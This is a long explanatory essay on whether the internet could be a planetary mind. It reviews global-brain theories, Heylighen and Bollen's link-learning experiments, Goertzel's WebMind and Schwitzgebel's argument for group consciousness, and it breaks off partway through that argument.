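# Is the Internet a Planetary Mind, or Could It Become One?

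## What the claim says and what it is about

A planetary mind would be a single mind whose parts are spread across the Earth and connected by the internet. Some writers and scientists have proposed that such a mind already exists, or that the internet, perhaps together with the people who use it, could become one. The idea is older than the internet, but since the 1990s a small number of neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have treated it as a question that can be answered. They disagree, partly because they mean different things by "internet" and "mind".

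The question is more than science fiction for two reasons. The first is the Internet's size. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whose estimate appears in Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), multiplied the world's several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each. He got about 10^18 transistors, a thousand times his figure for the synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in a human brain. The second is the view, common among AI researchers and most philosophers by Slate's account, that what a mind is made of doesn't matter. Together, these make it hard to say why brain tissue should be able to think and a planet's worth of chips and wires should not. Koch went as far as to say that "even today it might 'feel like something' to be the Internet".

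The count alone is a poor argument, since a synapse is more complex than a transistor, which is a simple switch. Koch granted that the two architectures are very different and said he isn't worried about the prospect. The physicist Sean Carroll told Slate that having a brain's computing capacity is a long way from being conscious, and that nothing like natural selection is pushing the internet toward consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks there could be a planetary mind that feels nothing. He agreed that the internet could serve as the physical basis of a planetary mind, but called it "unlikely in the extreme" that it would have any sort of consciousness.

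### Where the idea came from

Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces the idea to nineteenth-century sociology. Herbert Spencer held that society is an organism, but he did not think it had a mind, because consciousness in a society is spread among all its members and no single part becomes the organ of thought. H. G. Wells, in *World Brain* (1938), wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia, constantly revised and open to everyone, which he hoped would give humanity a common understanding and bring peace. Despite the title, he was describing a large, staffed library rather than a mind. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin made a much stronger claim. He believed that evolution raises complexity and consciousness together, and that a worldwide web of thought and communication, which he called the noosphere, would encircle the Earth and become a kind of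 "super-consciousness".

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, introduced the name "global brain" in a 1982 book. He argued that a new level of organisation tends to appear once about 10 billion units are tightly but flexibly coupled, as with the atoms in a simple cell or the cells in the human cortex, and that the world's population was getting close to that number. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) added computers as active processors alongside people, and made the threshold depend on the number and type of connections and the level of activity as well as the number of people. Heylighen rejects the supposed threshold of 10 billion because the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. In 1996 he and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which Heylighen,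 who was based in Brussels, chaired. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, published by Heise, he complained that no earlier proposal made clear how the network would learn, think or find new concepts. He and his student Johan Bollen tried to fill that gap with procedures that would strengthen web links as they were used.

### Three things people call "the internet"

The first is the physical network, which consists of computers, cables, radio links, and the protocols the machines use to exchange data. The second is the web, which is about twenty years younger and consists of the linked documents and services that run on that network. The Computer History Museum's *What's the Difference Between the Internet and the Web?* describes the internet as a way of transporting content and the web as software for using it, and notes that many people use one word for both.

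The third candidate is humanity together with the other two, which is what the Brussels group usually means. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* defines the global brain as the emerging intelligent network of all the people on the planet, with their computers and communication links. "All" is still an exaggeration. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, now use the internet and 2 billion do not. In low-income countries, 32% of people use it.

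A case from the early 1990s shows why it matters which of these "the internet" refers to. RSA-129 was a number-theory problem in cryptography that people had thought unsolvable. Mayer-Kress and Barczys report that a group of MIT students and some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries solved it over the internet after about eight months of coordinated work. If "the internet" means people and computers acting together, then it solved the problem, and no single member could easily have done the same. The cables and the machines that direct traffic along them did not solve it, since they only carried the volunteers' messages as they would any others. The web did not solve it either, because a set of linked pages does no arithmetic.

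*Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996), a memo from the board that oversees the internet's architecture, records the community's belief that "the intelligence is end to end rather than hidden in the network". The network's job is to move packets of data efficiently, and it should keep as little record as it can of the exchanges that pass through it. Everything else belongs at the edges, which include data centres full of powerful machines. Anyone looking for a mind in the cables is therefore looking in the part that the internet's engineers deliberately kept simple.

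Supporters of the global brain sometimes give two answers to the same question. On whether the global brain will become conscious, the Brussels FAQ says that the global community is slowly becoming aware of itself, but that the algorithms meant to make the web more intelligent cannot yet monitor themselves.

### Four strengths of "mind"

In the weakest version of the claim, "mind" is a figure of speech. Heylighen writes that the net appears to be turning into a nervous system for humanity. He calls the global brain a metaphor, although he wants to move from the metaphor to working models. A metaphor can be fruitful or misleading, but it cannot be false in the way a hypothesis can, so nobody needs to refute this version.

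A stronger claim is that the network has collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to solve problems, measured for the group as a whole. Ants are the standard example, because a colony finds food efficiently although each ant has little intelligence. The RSA-129 volunteers had collective intelligence too. Claims of this sort can be tested in the ordinary way, by comparing what the group achieves with what its members achieve alone.

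A still stronger claim is that the network is an agent with aims. Philosophers call a company or a court a group agent because it has beliefs and aims as a group and acts on them. Many systems solve problems without being agents. A market, for example, matches supply to demand without having aims of its own. The Brussels FAQ gives the market as its best analogy for the global brain and denies that the global brain is an autonomous system that might stop obeying commands, so its claim is weaker than agency.

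The strongest claim is that the network is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own. Agency does not guarantee consciousness. A company can plan, sue and revise its decisions, but few people think it feels anything.

A system could satisfy one of the four without satisfying all the ones before it. The conscious internet that Koch described to Slate would be like a newborn, "utterly naive to the world" and possibly without any instinct to survive. It would feel, but it would have hardly any aims and no great skill at solving problems. So even if people online solve problems well, we can infer little from that alone about whether the internet feels anything.

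In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008) tried to turn a lyrical notion into a falsifiable claim. He hypothesized that all the computing devices online together form "a superorganism of computation with its own emergent behaviors". A superorganism, such as a honeybee colony, is an organism whose parts are themselves fairly independent organisms. Kelly split his hypothesis into four assertions, each stronger than the last, which he also took to be stages of development.

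| Kelly's level | Evidence he offered | What he predicted |
|---|---|---|
| I. A manufactured superorganism | A clear boundary (a device is inside while it communicates with the rest); growth of nearly 66% a year; servers that use about 11 watts per kilogram, against 1 to 10 for living cells | Further growth, and energy use per kilogram close to that of a living body |
| II. An autonomous superorganism | Traffic with a fractal pattern; feedback rules that relieve congestion; floods of traffic from networks of up to a million hijacked computers | More feedback loops and more self-managing traffic within a decade |
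| III. An autonomous, smart superorganism | Google's progress in spelling and translation; Amazon's skill at anticipating what people will buy | More languages, more questions answered, more money handled, and a system harder to turn off |
| IV. An autonomous, conscious superorganism | No positive evidence, only suggestions about where to look | An active map of itself that helps to control it |

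Kelly suspected that the network had passed through the first two levels and was "presently entering level III", where it would be about as smart as a rat and no more self-aware than we think a rat is.

Level I is close to trivial, as Kelly says himself. The evidence for level II is thin. A network of hijacked computers is a poor example of self-government because a person controls it, and fractal patterns also appear in river levels and earthquakes, where nobody takes them as evidence of a self. Kelly's hypothesis is about devices, but much of his level III evidence for smartness is about companies building power plants, recruiting clever people and attracting investors, which is the work of executives and employees. Somewhere between levels II and III, the subject has changed from the machines to humanity together with the machines, and a reader who does not notice will credit the machines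 with the humans' intelligence. The level III predictions have largely come true since 2008, but they would have come true of any successful computing industry, whether or not it made up a superorganism.

Kelly's levels match the four strengths of "mind" only loosely. He deliberately leaves out the figure of speech. Level I requires less than collective problem-solving. Levels II and III include much of what is meant by agency and collective intelligence, though he puts autonomy before smartness. The two lists plainly agree only at the highest level.

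### Neurons, emergence and consciousness

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in the cell body and, if the combined input is strong enough, sends a pulse down another fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next, and much of learning consists of changes in how strongly synapses transmit. According to Mayer-Kress and Barczys, each neuron in the cortex receives input from between 10,000 and 100,000 others. The two best-known versions of the analogy disagree on what the "neurons" are. Mayer-Kress and Barczys compare a person at a workstation to the cell body, communication lines to axons and dendrites, and a message between users to a signal across a synapse. The Brussels group compares linked web pages to associated concepts in a brain.

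Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain also vary. Science Focus' *Could the internet become conscious* gives an average brain 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion (10^14) connections. Koch used 10^15. Mayer-Kress and Barczys allow up to 10^18, which would eliminate Koch's thousandfold margin for the internet, but this looks like a mistake because their own figures for cells and inputs multiply to 10^14 or 10^15. I would not base a conclusion on any of these numbers.

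Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts lack individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes it as depending on the parts while being partly autonomous from them. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two quite different ideas that the word covers. A phenomenon is weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards while every car in it drives forwards, which is surprising but could be worked out from the drivers' behaviour. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced from the lower level even in principle.

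Most of what the global-brain literature describes needs only the weak kind. Someone who knew what each volunteer and each computer did could explain the RSA-129 effort. Consciousness is the standard candidate for the strong kind, though whether it belongs there is disputed. If it does, no amount of surprising network behaviour will show that the network feels anything.

Philosophers call this kind of feeling phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. A person tasting coffee has it, for example, but the cup presumably doesn't. The Brussels FAQ uses "conscious" differently, to mean that a system is aware of events that affect its goals and, at a higher level, that it can reflect on its own functioning. Many well-designed control systems would be a little conscious by that standard. Even if the internet is conscious in the FAQ's sense, whether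 it has experiences remains an open question.

Materialism is the view that minds depend entirely on how physical stuff is organised. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, draws the conclusion in his title partly because he sees no principled reason to deny that a being could be scattered in space, provided that information ties its parts together. Functionalism is the narrower view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. A functionalist has no objection in principle to a mind made of silicon, or of people and silicon mixed. Other materialists may well object, and may hold that only living tissue organised in certain ways can feel. Koch, by contrast, takes consciousness to be a fundamental property of the universe, like mass or energy. His view is a modern relative of panpsychism, the old belief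 that something like mind exists in all physical things. The difficulty for anyone who holds such a view is explaining which collections of matter form a single subject.

### The three positions and where they part

There are three positions in this dispute. Heylighen and his colleagues hold the first, that the web works like a brain in important respects and that people can make it more so. Schwitzgebel's argument falls under the second, that a large group or network could literally be conscious. The third is that people online think together, often very well, without creating another mind. The first and third are closer than they sound, since someone can accept that the web resembles a brain and still deny that it has a mind. The three positions differ on four points.

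Integration comes first because a mind is supposed to be one thing. Two people thinking in separate rooms are two minds, however active each is. Brains seem to need some way of combining their work. Mayer-Kress and Barczys describe experiments in which some neurons in a cat's visual system respond to the orientation of a bar and others to the direction in which it moves. They favour the hypothesis that an animal sees one moving object only when the groups fire in step. They argue that in networks, too, retrieving vast amounts of information is no substitute for combining it. Koch raised a similar doubt in a 2013 interview with Wired, which Carvalho (2014) quoted on a web-standards mailing list. He said that whether the internet is more complex than a brain depends on how integrated it is. A brain's parts are connected all the time, while computers on the internet switch rapidly from one connection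 to another.

A self-model is a representation that a system has of itself as a whole and uses to guide what it does. Without one, a system can still react to damage in one of its parts, as the internet does when traffic flows around a broken link. It is much harder to see how it could act on behalf of the whole, because nothing in it distinguishes the whole from everything else. This is why Kelly's sign of level IV is that the system has a map of itself. The map has to belong to the system, though. A network chart on an engineer's wall is part of the engineer's knowledge, not the internet's, unless one has already decided to count the engineer as part of the mind.

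Goals matter because they distinguish an agent from a place where agents meet. If the network appears to want only what its users want, then "the network wants" is shorthand for "its users want". The Brussels FAQ more or less accepts this when it says that the global brain's overall goals will be those of humanity. A critic will ask for an aim that belongs to the whole and affects what the whole does. Companies arguably pass this test, since a firm can hold to a policy that most of its staff dislike, but it is less obvious what the internet's policy would be.

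The moral stakes depend on consciousness. Koch suggested to Slate that a large power failure might be something like pain for a conscious internet. If he is right, an engineer who shuts down part of the network may be hurting it as well as inconveniencing other people. Consciousness is also the hardest criterion to check from outside. Even if a network were integrated, had a model of itself and pursued its own aims, a sceptic could still ask whether it experiences anything. A functionalist will reply that no such question remains once a system has enough of the right organisation.

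## The case that the web works like a brain and can be made to learn

Heylighen and Bollen gave the brain analogy its most technical form in two papers for the same 1996 conference volume. *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) lays out the model, and *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) gives the learning rules and reports a trial of them with volunteers.

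### Documents as concepts, links as associations

Human memory is associative. Thinking of a dog tends to bring cats or barking to mind, and those thoughts lead to others. Similarly, a web document about dogs may link to one about cats, which has links of its own. In the model, documents therefore correspond to concepts and links to associations. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* makes the comparison at the level of neurons, likening links to synapses.

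The brain side of the comparison is slightly inconsistent. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, treats a web page as the equivalent of a neuron, but also says that a concept in the brain corresponds to an assembly of neurons. This matters less than it might seem, because the learning rules work the same way whatever the units are. They require only a set of connected units and some signal for when to strengthen a connection.

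That signal is use, as in Hebbian learning, which is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb and strengthens the connection between two units that are active together or in close succession. On the web, a document counts as active while somebody is reading it. If many people read document B shortly after document A, the link from A to B should become stronger, and a link that hardly anyone follows should fade. Unlike a neuron, which fires largely because other neurons have fired, a document becomes active only when a person opens it, so the web in this model learns from human brains. Heylighen and Bollen count this as an advantage, because the links would absorb the knowledge of everyone who used them.

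Bollen and Heylighen did not think the web of 1996 was already doing this. They pointed out that neural networks normally guide behaviour towards a goal, while the web only stored information. Neural networks also correct their errors, because their knowledge shapes their behaviour and feedback on the effects of that behaviour changes their knowledge. The web had no such loop. "It evolves, but does not adapt," they wrote. The web changed only when individual authors added pages and links, often poorly organised ones, so the whole could be no better organised than its parts.

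Heylighen's earlier essay on Principia Cybernetica Web, *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain* (January 1995), gives the web more credit. It accepts that when many site owners keep adding links to related material, the web as a whole goes through a kind of associative learning. But people had to add all of those links by hand, and the 1996 papers set out to make the process automatic.

### Three rules and one path

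Bollen and Heylighen used three learning rules. The frequency rule adds 1 to the strength of a link each time a user follows it. When a user goes from A to B and then to C, the transitivity rule adds 0.5 to the link from A to C. When a user goes from A to B, the symmetry rule adds 0.3 to the link from B to A. Bollen and Heylighen took 1 as their unit and called the other two values largely arbitrary. Both are below 1 because a link the user chose is better evidence than one the program inferred.

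Their own illustration is a user who goes from "dog" to "cat" and then to "mouse". Those two clicks change five links:

| Link | Rule | Added strength |
|---|---|---|
| dog → cat | Frequency | 1 |
| cat → mouse | Frequency | 1 |
| dog → mouse | Transitivity | 0.5 |
| cat → dog | Symmetry | 0.3 |
| mouse → cat | Symmetry | 0.3 |

The link from "mouse" to "dog" gains nothing, because symmetry reverses only the steps the user took. Two people who go from "dog" to "mouse" through "cat" strengthen the direct link as much as one person who chooses it.

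Frequency alone could never create new links, since users can only follow links they can see. The other two rules add new links, and frequency then separates the good ones from the bad. Bollen and Heylighen compare this to variation and selection in evolution. Suppose a user goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese". Transitivity strengthens a link from "cat" to "cheese", which is probably a poor one. No rule ever weakens a link, but if nobody follows this one, other links will soon outrank it.

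Over time, the rules can link pages that were many steps apart. Once enough people have gone from A to C through B, a direct link from A to C appears on A's page. People can then go from A to C to D, which strengthens a link from A to D, and so on until one link replaces a whole chain. Transitivity and symmetry can also connect two words that both point to a third. If "dog" and "cat" both link to "pet", users who go from "cat" to "pet" strengthen the reverse link from "pet" to "cat". Others can then go from "dog" to "pet" to "cat", which creates a link from "dog" to "cat" that nobody designed. Each update involves documents at most two steps apart, so no central planner needs to see the whole network. This is ordinary weak emergence, since anyone with a record of the clicks could work out the result.

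### Two experiments with 150 nouns

For the test, Bollen and Heylighen took the 150 most frequent nouns in the LOB corpus, a standard collection of printed British English. This gives 22,500 possible links, counting each word's link to itself. A program on a single server gave the links small random strengths to start with. Each visitor started at a random word and saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, in order, and could call up ten more. The visitor was asked to choose the word most strongly associated with the one at the top of the page. The chosen word then came up with its own list, and the visitor carried on until they lost interest, after about ten steps on average. The program updated the strengths and re-sorted the lists after every choice.

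They ran the experiment twice, three months apart, with volunteers recruited through newsgroups and mailing lists. The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry. The 1996 paper reports over 600 participants for each run. Bollen and Heylighen's follow-up, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, explains that they estimated this number from page requests, assuming that most people came only once. The first run received 4,600 requests, so at ten per visit, 460 people would be closer. The difference matters little, because the network learned from choices, regardless of how many people made them.

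Order appeared quickly. After about 2,500 selections, which is only 17 per word on average, most words had links to large groups of related words. The list for "mind" in the second run is the authors' main example:

| Rank | At the start | After 600 selections | After 4,200 selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | thought | thought |
| 2 | order | idea | idea |
| 3 | figure | research | knowledge |
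| 4 | party | problem | view |
| 5 | question | need | education |
| 6 | school | light | theory |
| 7 | act | development | development |
| 8 | history | change | research |
| 9 | fact | view | change |
| 10 | wife | law | problem |

The selections in the table are those made anywhere in the network, so only a small share of the first 600 can have been made at "mind" itself. (The two papers print different lists for 1,200 and 2,400 selections, but they agree on the stages shown here.)

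Some of this speed comes from the size of the bonuses. The initial random strengths were less than 0.1, according to the follow-up, so even a single symmetry bonus of 0.3 lifted a link above every link that had received none. Later, when the strongest links had accumulated large totals, another bonus made hardly any difference and the order stopped changing. A stable order is therefore not necessarily the best one. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledge that the fixed size of the bonuses explains at least part of the slowdown.

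The groups of words are more impressive, because the rules act only on single links and contain no instruction to form groups. A cluster analysis of the second network found nine sets of densely connected words. The researchers named them Time, Space, Movement, Control, Cognition, Intimacy, Vitality, Society and Office. "Time" is a very coherent group, consisting of age, time, century, day, evening, moment, period, week and year. "Intimacy" is looser and includes church, music and figure as well as love and family. The published clusters contain 83 of the 150 words, and about a third of those 83 belong to Cognition.

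Users tend to pick from the top of a list, so an early accident could in principle have reinforced itself until it fixed the outcome. The second run is some evidence against this, because it began with different random strengths and different volunteers, yet its clusters overlapped with those of the first by 76%. The correlation between the two final networks, given in the follow-up, was a more modest 0.58. Bollen and Heylighen say that two runs are not an adequate sample and that the overlap is not conclusive. They also found that at least six of the 20 strongest links in the second network had received their first bonuses from the program's transitivity or symmetry rules, before users began choosing them directly.

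The clearest failure was the "attractor effect". Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, whose paths created still more links into the same group. In the first run, nearly every path ended up among the same closely connected words. Visitors rarely reached words outside this group, so the lists for those words had little chance to improve and stayed poor. Symmetry reduced the imbalance in the second run, because every strong link into the popular group now produced a weaker link out of it, but some imbalance remained. Something similar could easily happen on the real web, where obscure documents are often the ones that most need better links.

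The experiments also had no independent measure of the volunteers' associations, so the follow-up replaced the volunteers with a programmed browser whose associations were known. The browser trained 20 networks with 3,000 selections each. On average, the networks correlated at 0.79 with one another and at 0.82 with the browser's own associations. Those associations came from the earlier human experiments. The follow-up acknowledges that this looks circular, but the test only needed some known structure to see whether the rules would recover it. The rules recovered it, at least when the browser chose consistently.

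All this makes a good case that a network can absorb associations from its users. But the volunteers had a much simpler task than ordinary web users. They were only choosing the best association, so nearly every click carried the information that the rules needed. On the web, a promising link may lead to a useless document, and the click then rewards a mistake. Bollen and Heylighen suggest rewarding a link only if the reader stays on the page long enough or follows another link from it. A later extension in *Learning Webs* would scale the reward to the reader's interest in both documents and reduce it as the number of steps between them grows.

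The web's design also posed engineering obstacles. Through HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages, a server could already find out which page a visitor had just come from. Transitivity also requires knowing the page before that, and some way for one server to signal another to strengthen a link. Authors write their links into the text of a page, where a program can't easily change them, so the learned links would have to go in a separate list at the bottom.

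Critics objected that rewarding popular links would entrench conventional wisdom. Bollen and Heylighen replied that the author's own links would stay as they were, and that the readers of a specialised document are mostly specialists, whose choices would lead to other specialised documents. This is plausible for a document on quantum mechanics, but less reassuring for one full of errors that appeals mainly to people who already believe them. The experiments could not settle the question because every volunteer was about equally competent to judge every word.

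### From learning to thinking

A network that has learned good associations is still only a memory. To get from memory to thought, Heylighen and Bollen borrowed spreading activation, a mechanism from models of human memory. A search first activates some documents, each according to how relevant it seems to the question. Each active document then passes activation along its links, sending more through stronger links. If a document receives activation from several links, the amounts add up and it passes activation on in turn. The process repeats until a satisfactory answer stands out or the activation is too weak to matter.

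Suppose someone searches for "pet" and "disease", and each word starts with an activation of 1. (The numbers are invented.) "Pet" has a link of strength 0.8 to "animal" and one of 0.5 to "veterinary science". "Disease" has a link of 0.8 to "illness" and one of 0.4 to "veterinary science". After one round, "animal" and "illness" each have an activation of 0.8, but "veterinary science" has 0.9 and ranks first, although it was not the strongest associate of either word.

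Heylighen and Bollen give the example of a dog that keeps licking a mirror. The explanation might be that certain animals like to touch glass. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" may miss a document that says this, because the document contains none of those words. Activation could still reach it by spreading from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass".

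In 1999 Heylighen, in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web*, put the idea into an equation. The relevance R of a document j is

R(j) = K(j) × Σ P(i→j) × R(i)

where K(j) measures how well the document matches the keywords, P(i→j) is the strength of the link from document i, and the sum runs over all the documents that link to j. Because K multiplies everything else, a document that doesn't match the keywords at all gets a relevance of zero however much activation reaches it. If K counted only literal matches, that would rule out the very document that explains the dog. Heylighen's way out is to let K measure similarity of meaning, but then the keyword matcher is doing some of the work that the links were supposed to do.

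Heylighen and Bollen tried spreading activation on their 150 nouns. Given "control" and "society", the network produced "government", and given "building", "work" and "paper", it produced "office". In an article for Heise, Heylighen compares this to a French television game in which players guess a word from clues, and judges that the network played about as well as a person, within the limits of its vocabulary. He gives no scores, so this judgment is an impression.

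Spreading activation is much harder on the real web. According to the 1995 essay, a person browsing follows one link at a time, so activation takes a single path and doesn't really spread. A program could follow many links at once, but after a few rounds it would be tracking a huge part of the web. Heylighen suggests restricting the search to a small region or having the program always explore the most active unexplored document next. Heylighen and Bollen imagined small programs called software agents spreading the activation. An agent would travel from document to document and split into copies where the links branched, with each copy carrying part of the activation. A cut-off would stop the copies from overrunning the network like a virus. Heylighen and Bollen regard such agents as "wholly analogous to thoughts" moving through a brain.

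These mechanisms belong to a longer sequence of stages, which Heylighen and Bollen adapted from the Russian computer scientist Valentin Turchin's theory of evolution. The simplest nervous systems connect each sensor directly to a muscle. In more complex ones, fixed pathways interconnect and form a rudimentary brain, and they placed the network of 1996 at about this stage. In the next stage, learning, the connections adapt automatically. Thinking follows, which they define as the ability to combine concepts that have no existing association in the network.

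The last stage is "metarationality", in which the system forms new concepts, rules and models and so changes its own way of thinking. If a search of the whole web showed that most mirror-licking dogs had a certain nervous disease, the web might infer that mirror-licking is a symptom, even if nobody had written that down. It might also notice gaps and contradictions in its knowledge and ask the people most likely to resolve them. With good enough interfaces, thoughts could pass from one user to the web and on to another, and the web would become a "brain of brains".

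The evidence gets weaker with each stage. Two experiments and a simulation supported the claim about learning, but only a word game supported the one about thinking. For metarationality, Heylighen and Bollen could cite only a collection of statistical and machine-learning techniques that, they conceded, nobody had yet integrated. Their definition of thinking is also undemanding. A program that gets from "control" and "society" to "government" has combined two concepts usefully, but it has no purpose of its own and only serves that of the person who typed the clues.

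### Goertzel's World Wide Brain

The mathematician Ben Goertzel gave machines a much larger role than Heylighen did. His essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, from about 1996, proposed that web pages should run programs as well as display text. Each page could then act as a neuron, or better, a cluster of neurons, with links as the synapses. The pages themselves would exchange activation, look for patterns and create links to one another, whereas in Heylighen's model the web learns from the people who move through it. In 2007 Heylighen wrote nearly the opposite of Goertzel, that the network could support learning and thinking without sophisticated AI programs, so long as it organised its streams of information well.

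Goertzel wanted to use the whole web because no single computer of the time came anywhere near the computing power of a brain. He thought that building one giant machine would be self-defeating because chips were improving so quickly. If a team took three years to wire together 100,000 of the best chips of 1996, the result would be only as powerful as 25,000 of the best chips of 1999. The web avoided this problem because the owners of its parts were always replacing them.

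He thought that intelligent programs, however many were online, would form a mind only if they were organised in the right way, just as pieces of cortex wired together at random would not make a working brain. He based his plan for that organisation on the psynet model, his own theory of mind, which describes a mind as a population of processes that constantly transform and recreate one another. These processes form both a hierarchy, in which simple patterns build up into complex ones, and a web of associations. In WebMind, his design for the internet, a new page would move around until it settled among related pages, and the system would add its own weighted links alongside those that people had made. Higher levels would represent patterns among pages, then patterns among those patterns.

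This fills a gap in the Brussels model, which covers how links get stronger in detail but not how new concepts form, beyond a little. But there is less evidence for it. Goertzel himself says that the psynet model was consistent with what was known about minds, but that no specific and definitive test had confirmed it. The essay promises a public prototype for mid-1997 but reports no experiment comparable to the Brussels one with 150 nouns.

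By 2011 Goertzel had also stopped expecting the web itself to be the mind. In an interview with Heylighen, published online by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, he expected human-level AI to run on a fairly modest network of computers, with the rest of the internet as a background resource. He predicted that such systems would come to dominate the global brain and that some would eventually leave it behind. Heylighen thought the rest of the internet was more important, because an AI without the vast store of data that people had put online could solve few real problems.

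### Where the learning went

Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web to store what it learned in its own links, where every reader could benefit from it. Versions of their idea spread, but most did not store what they learned in links that every reader could use.

The earliest success was link ranking. PageRank, which became the basis of Google's search engine, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves rank highly. This definition is circular, so the program starts with provisional scores and recalculates them until they settle. Heylighen praised the results in 1999 but called the method static, because it uses links that authors have already made and ignores how readers use them. In 2007 he still thought that rankings would probably improve if links were adjusted according to use. PageRank computes its scores from public links and stores them in the search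 company's index, leaving the links themselves unchanged.

Recommendation systems are closer to the three rules because they learn from behaviour. Amazon's bookshop was already listing other books that a book's buyers had bought. Heylighen suggested a similar system for documents, in which the strength of the link from y to x would be the share of y's readers who had also read x. If 100 people read y and 40 of them also read x, the link from y to x has a strength of 0.4. If x has 1,000 readers, the link from x to y is only 0.04, which stops popular documents from swamping the rest. In the 2011 interview he compared such systems to the strengthening of links and the spread of activation in a brain, and said he had more or less forecast them in 1996.

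A company keeps these learned associations in its database and decides who sees them. A service called Alexa came close to the original plan in the late 1990s by adding a list of related links to the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers, but it didn't publish its method either. Heylighen told Goertzel that commercial secrecy was "a major obstacle" to a true global brain. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an item is at the top because somebody paid for it, and they can't improve a secret method.

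Wikipedia is the best example of learning that did end up in the web itself. When an editor corrects an article or adds a link, every later reader gets the improvement, and anyone can inspect the page's history. Heylighen admitted that he had failed to foresee wikis. Wikis also rely on people to choose and add links by hand, a method the 1996 papers hoped to replace.

In language models, the systems behind today's AI chatbots, the learning happens even further from the web's links. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains a program to predict how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, or parameters. This is an error-correcting loop of the general kind that Bollen and Heylighen found missing from the web. Heylighen and Bollen also argued, largely correctly, that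 AI had stalled for lack of common-sense knowledge and that millions of people adding to the web would supply it. But the knowledge ended up in the parameters of particular models, and training a model on a page about dogs doesn't change that page's links. Some developers let anyone download the parameters, which makes the learning less private but doesn't put it back into the web.

Chatbots may also reduce the browsing that the three rules depend on. Someone who once went from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse" across three websites can now ask a question and read a single answer. If they open none of the pages behind it, they leave no path for the web to learn from. Any record of what they wanted to know stays with the company that runs the chatbot.

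Heylighen could reply, as he told Goertzel, that it hardly matters whether an intelligent system runs on a few computers or across the whole internet, because that is only a question of hardware. His own experiment supports him, since one program on one server held all the link strengths for the 150 nouns, and the network still learned well. That made it more like a company's recommendation system than the web. But all the volunteers trained the same network and saw the same lists, whereas Google, Amazon and the developers of language models each train their own systems, and what one learns from its users does not automatically reach the others. The technical case for a learning web has held up well, but the result has been separate learners that draw on the web, while the web's own links still change mainly when somebody edits a page.

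## The case that a group or network could be conscious

A web that learned from its readers as Heylighen and Bollen hoped could still feel nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts instead with what materialists think makes a brain conscious, and asks whether anything large and scattered has the same features. His example is the United States, not the internet. He treats the country as a concrete thing spread out in space, with people as some or all of its parts. He argues that if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens. He means this literally, so many Americans feeling angry at the same time would not count as the country having an experience.

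### From rabbits to a country

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rabbits are conscious. Their bodies and nervous systems are a lot like ours, so a materialist has little reason to deny it.
2. Naturally evolved aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies scattered in space, or brains made of insects. Gaps between the parts are therefore no bar to consciousness, and neither are living parts.
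4. If a rabbit's intelligence is enough for consciousness on Earth, it is enough for aliens of these kinds. A scattered being can therefore be conscious without being clever or able to describe its experiences.
5. The United States is a scattered being with the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

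Schwitzgebel invented two species to support step 3. Sirian supersquids are as intelligent as people, but most of their brain is in their thousand tentacles, and their nerves carry light instead of slow chemical signals. A supersquid can detach its limbs and send them across the sea, and its thinking hardly suffers because the limbs keep exchanging light signals. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, act like people and love Shakespeare, though they think at about a tenth of our speed. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system, but no single insect knows who Shakespeare is.

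These creatures only have to be physically possible, because a general theory of consciousness should cover every possible case. Schwitzgebel calls our reluctance to credit scattered beings with minds "contiguism", by analogy with racism. He also imagines a rabbit-like squid whose limbs become more independent over many generations, until the central body does little except produce new limbs, and the body and limbs together move into a hive. There is no clear point at which the individual becomes a group.

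The stories stipulate, though, that a supersquid's roving limbs are as well integrated as attached ones, and that an anthead's insects can respond to one another's individual nerve impulses. This makes it plausible that gaps don't matter as long as integration survives them, but leaves open whether it does in a real group.

For step 5, Schwitzgebel begins with the amount of information that Americans exchange. He compares this with the brain's 10^14 or so connections. The United States has only about 3 × 10^8 people, but a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans look at is largely the work of other people. Suppose that just 1/300 of this stimulation counts as information passing from person to person:

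3 × 10^8 people × 10^8 cells ÷ 300 = 10^14 connections

He also estimates that if 1/300 of the population is watching online video at 1 megabit per second, a million people are receiving a total of 10^12 bits per second.

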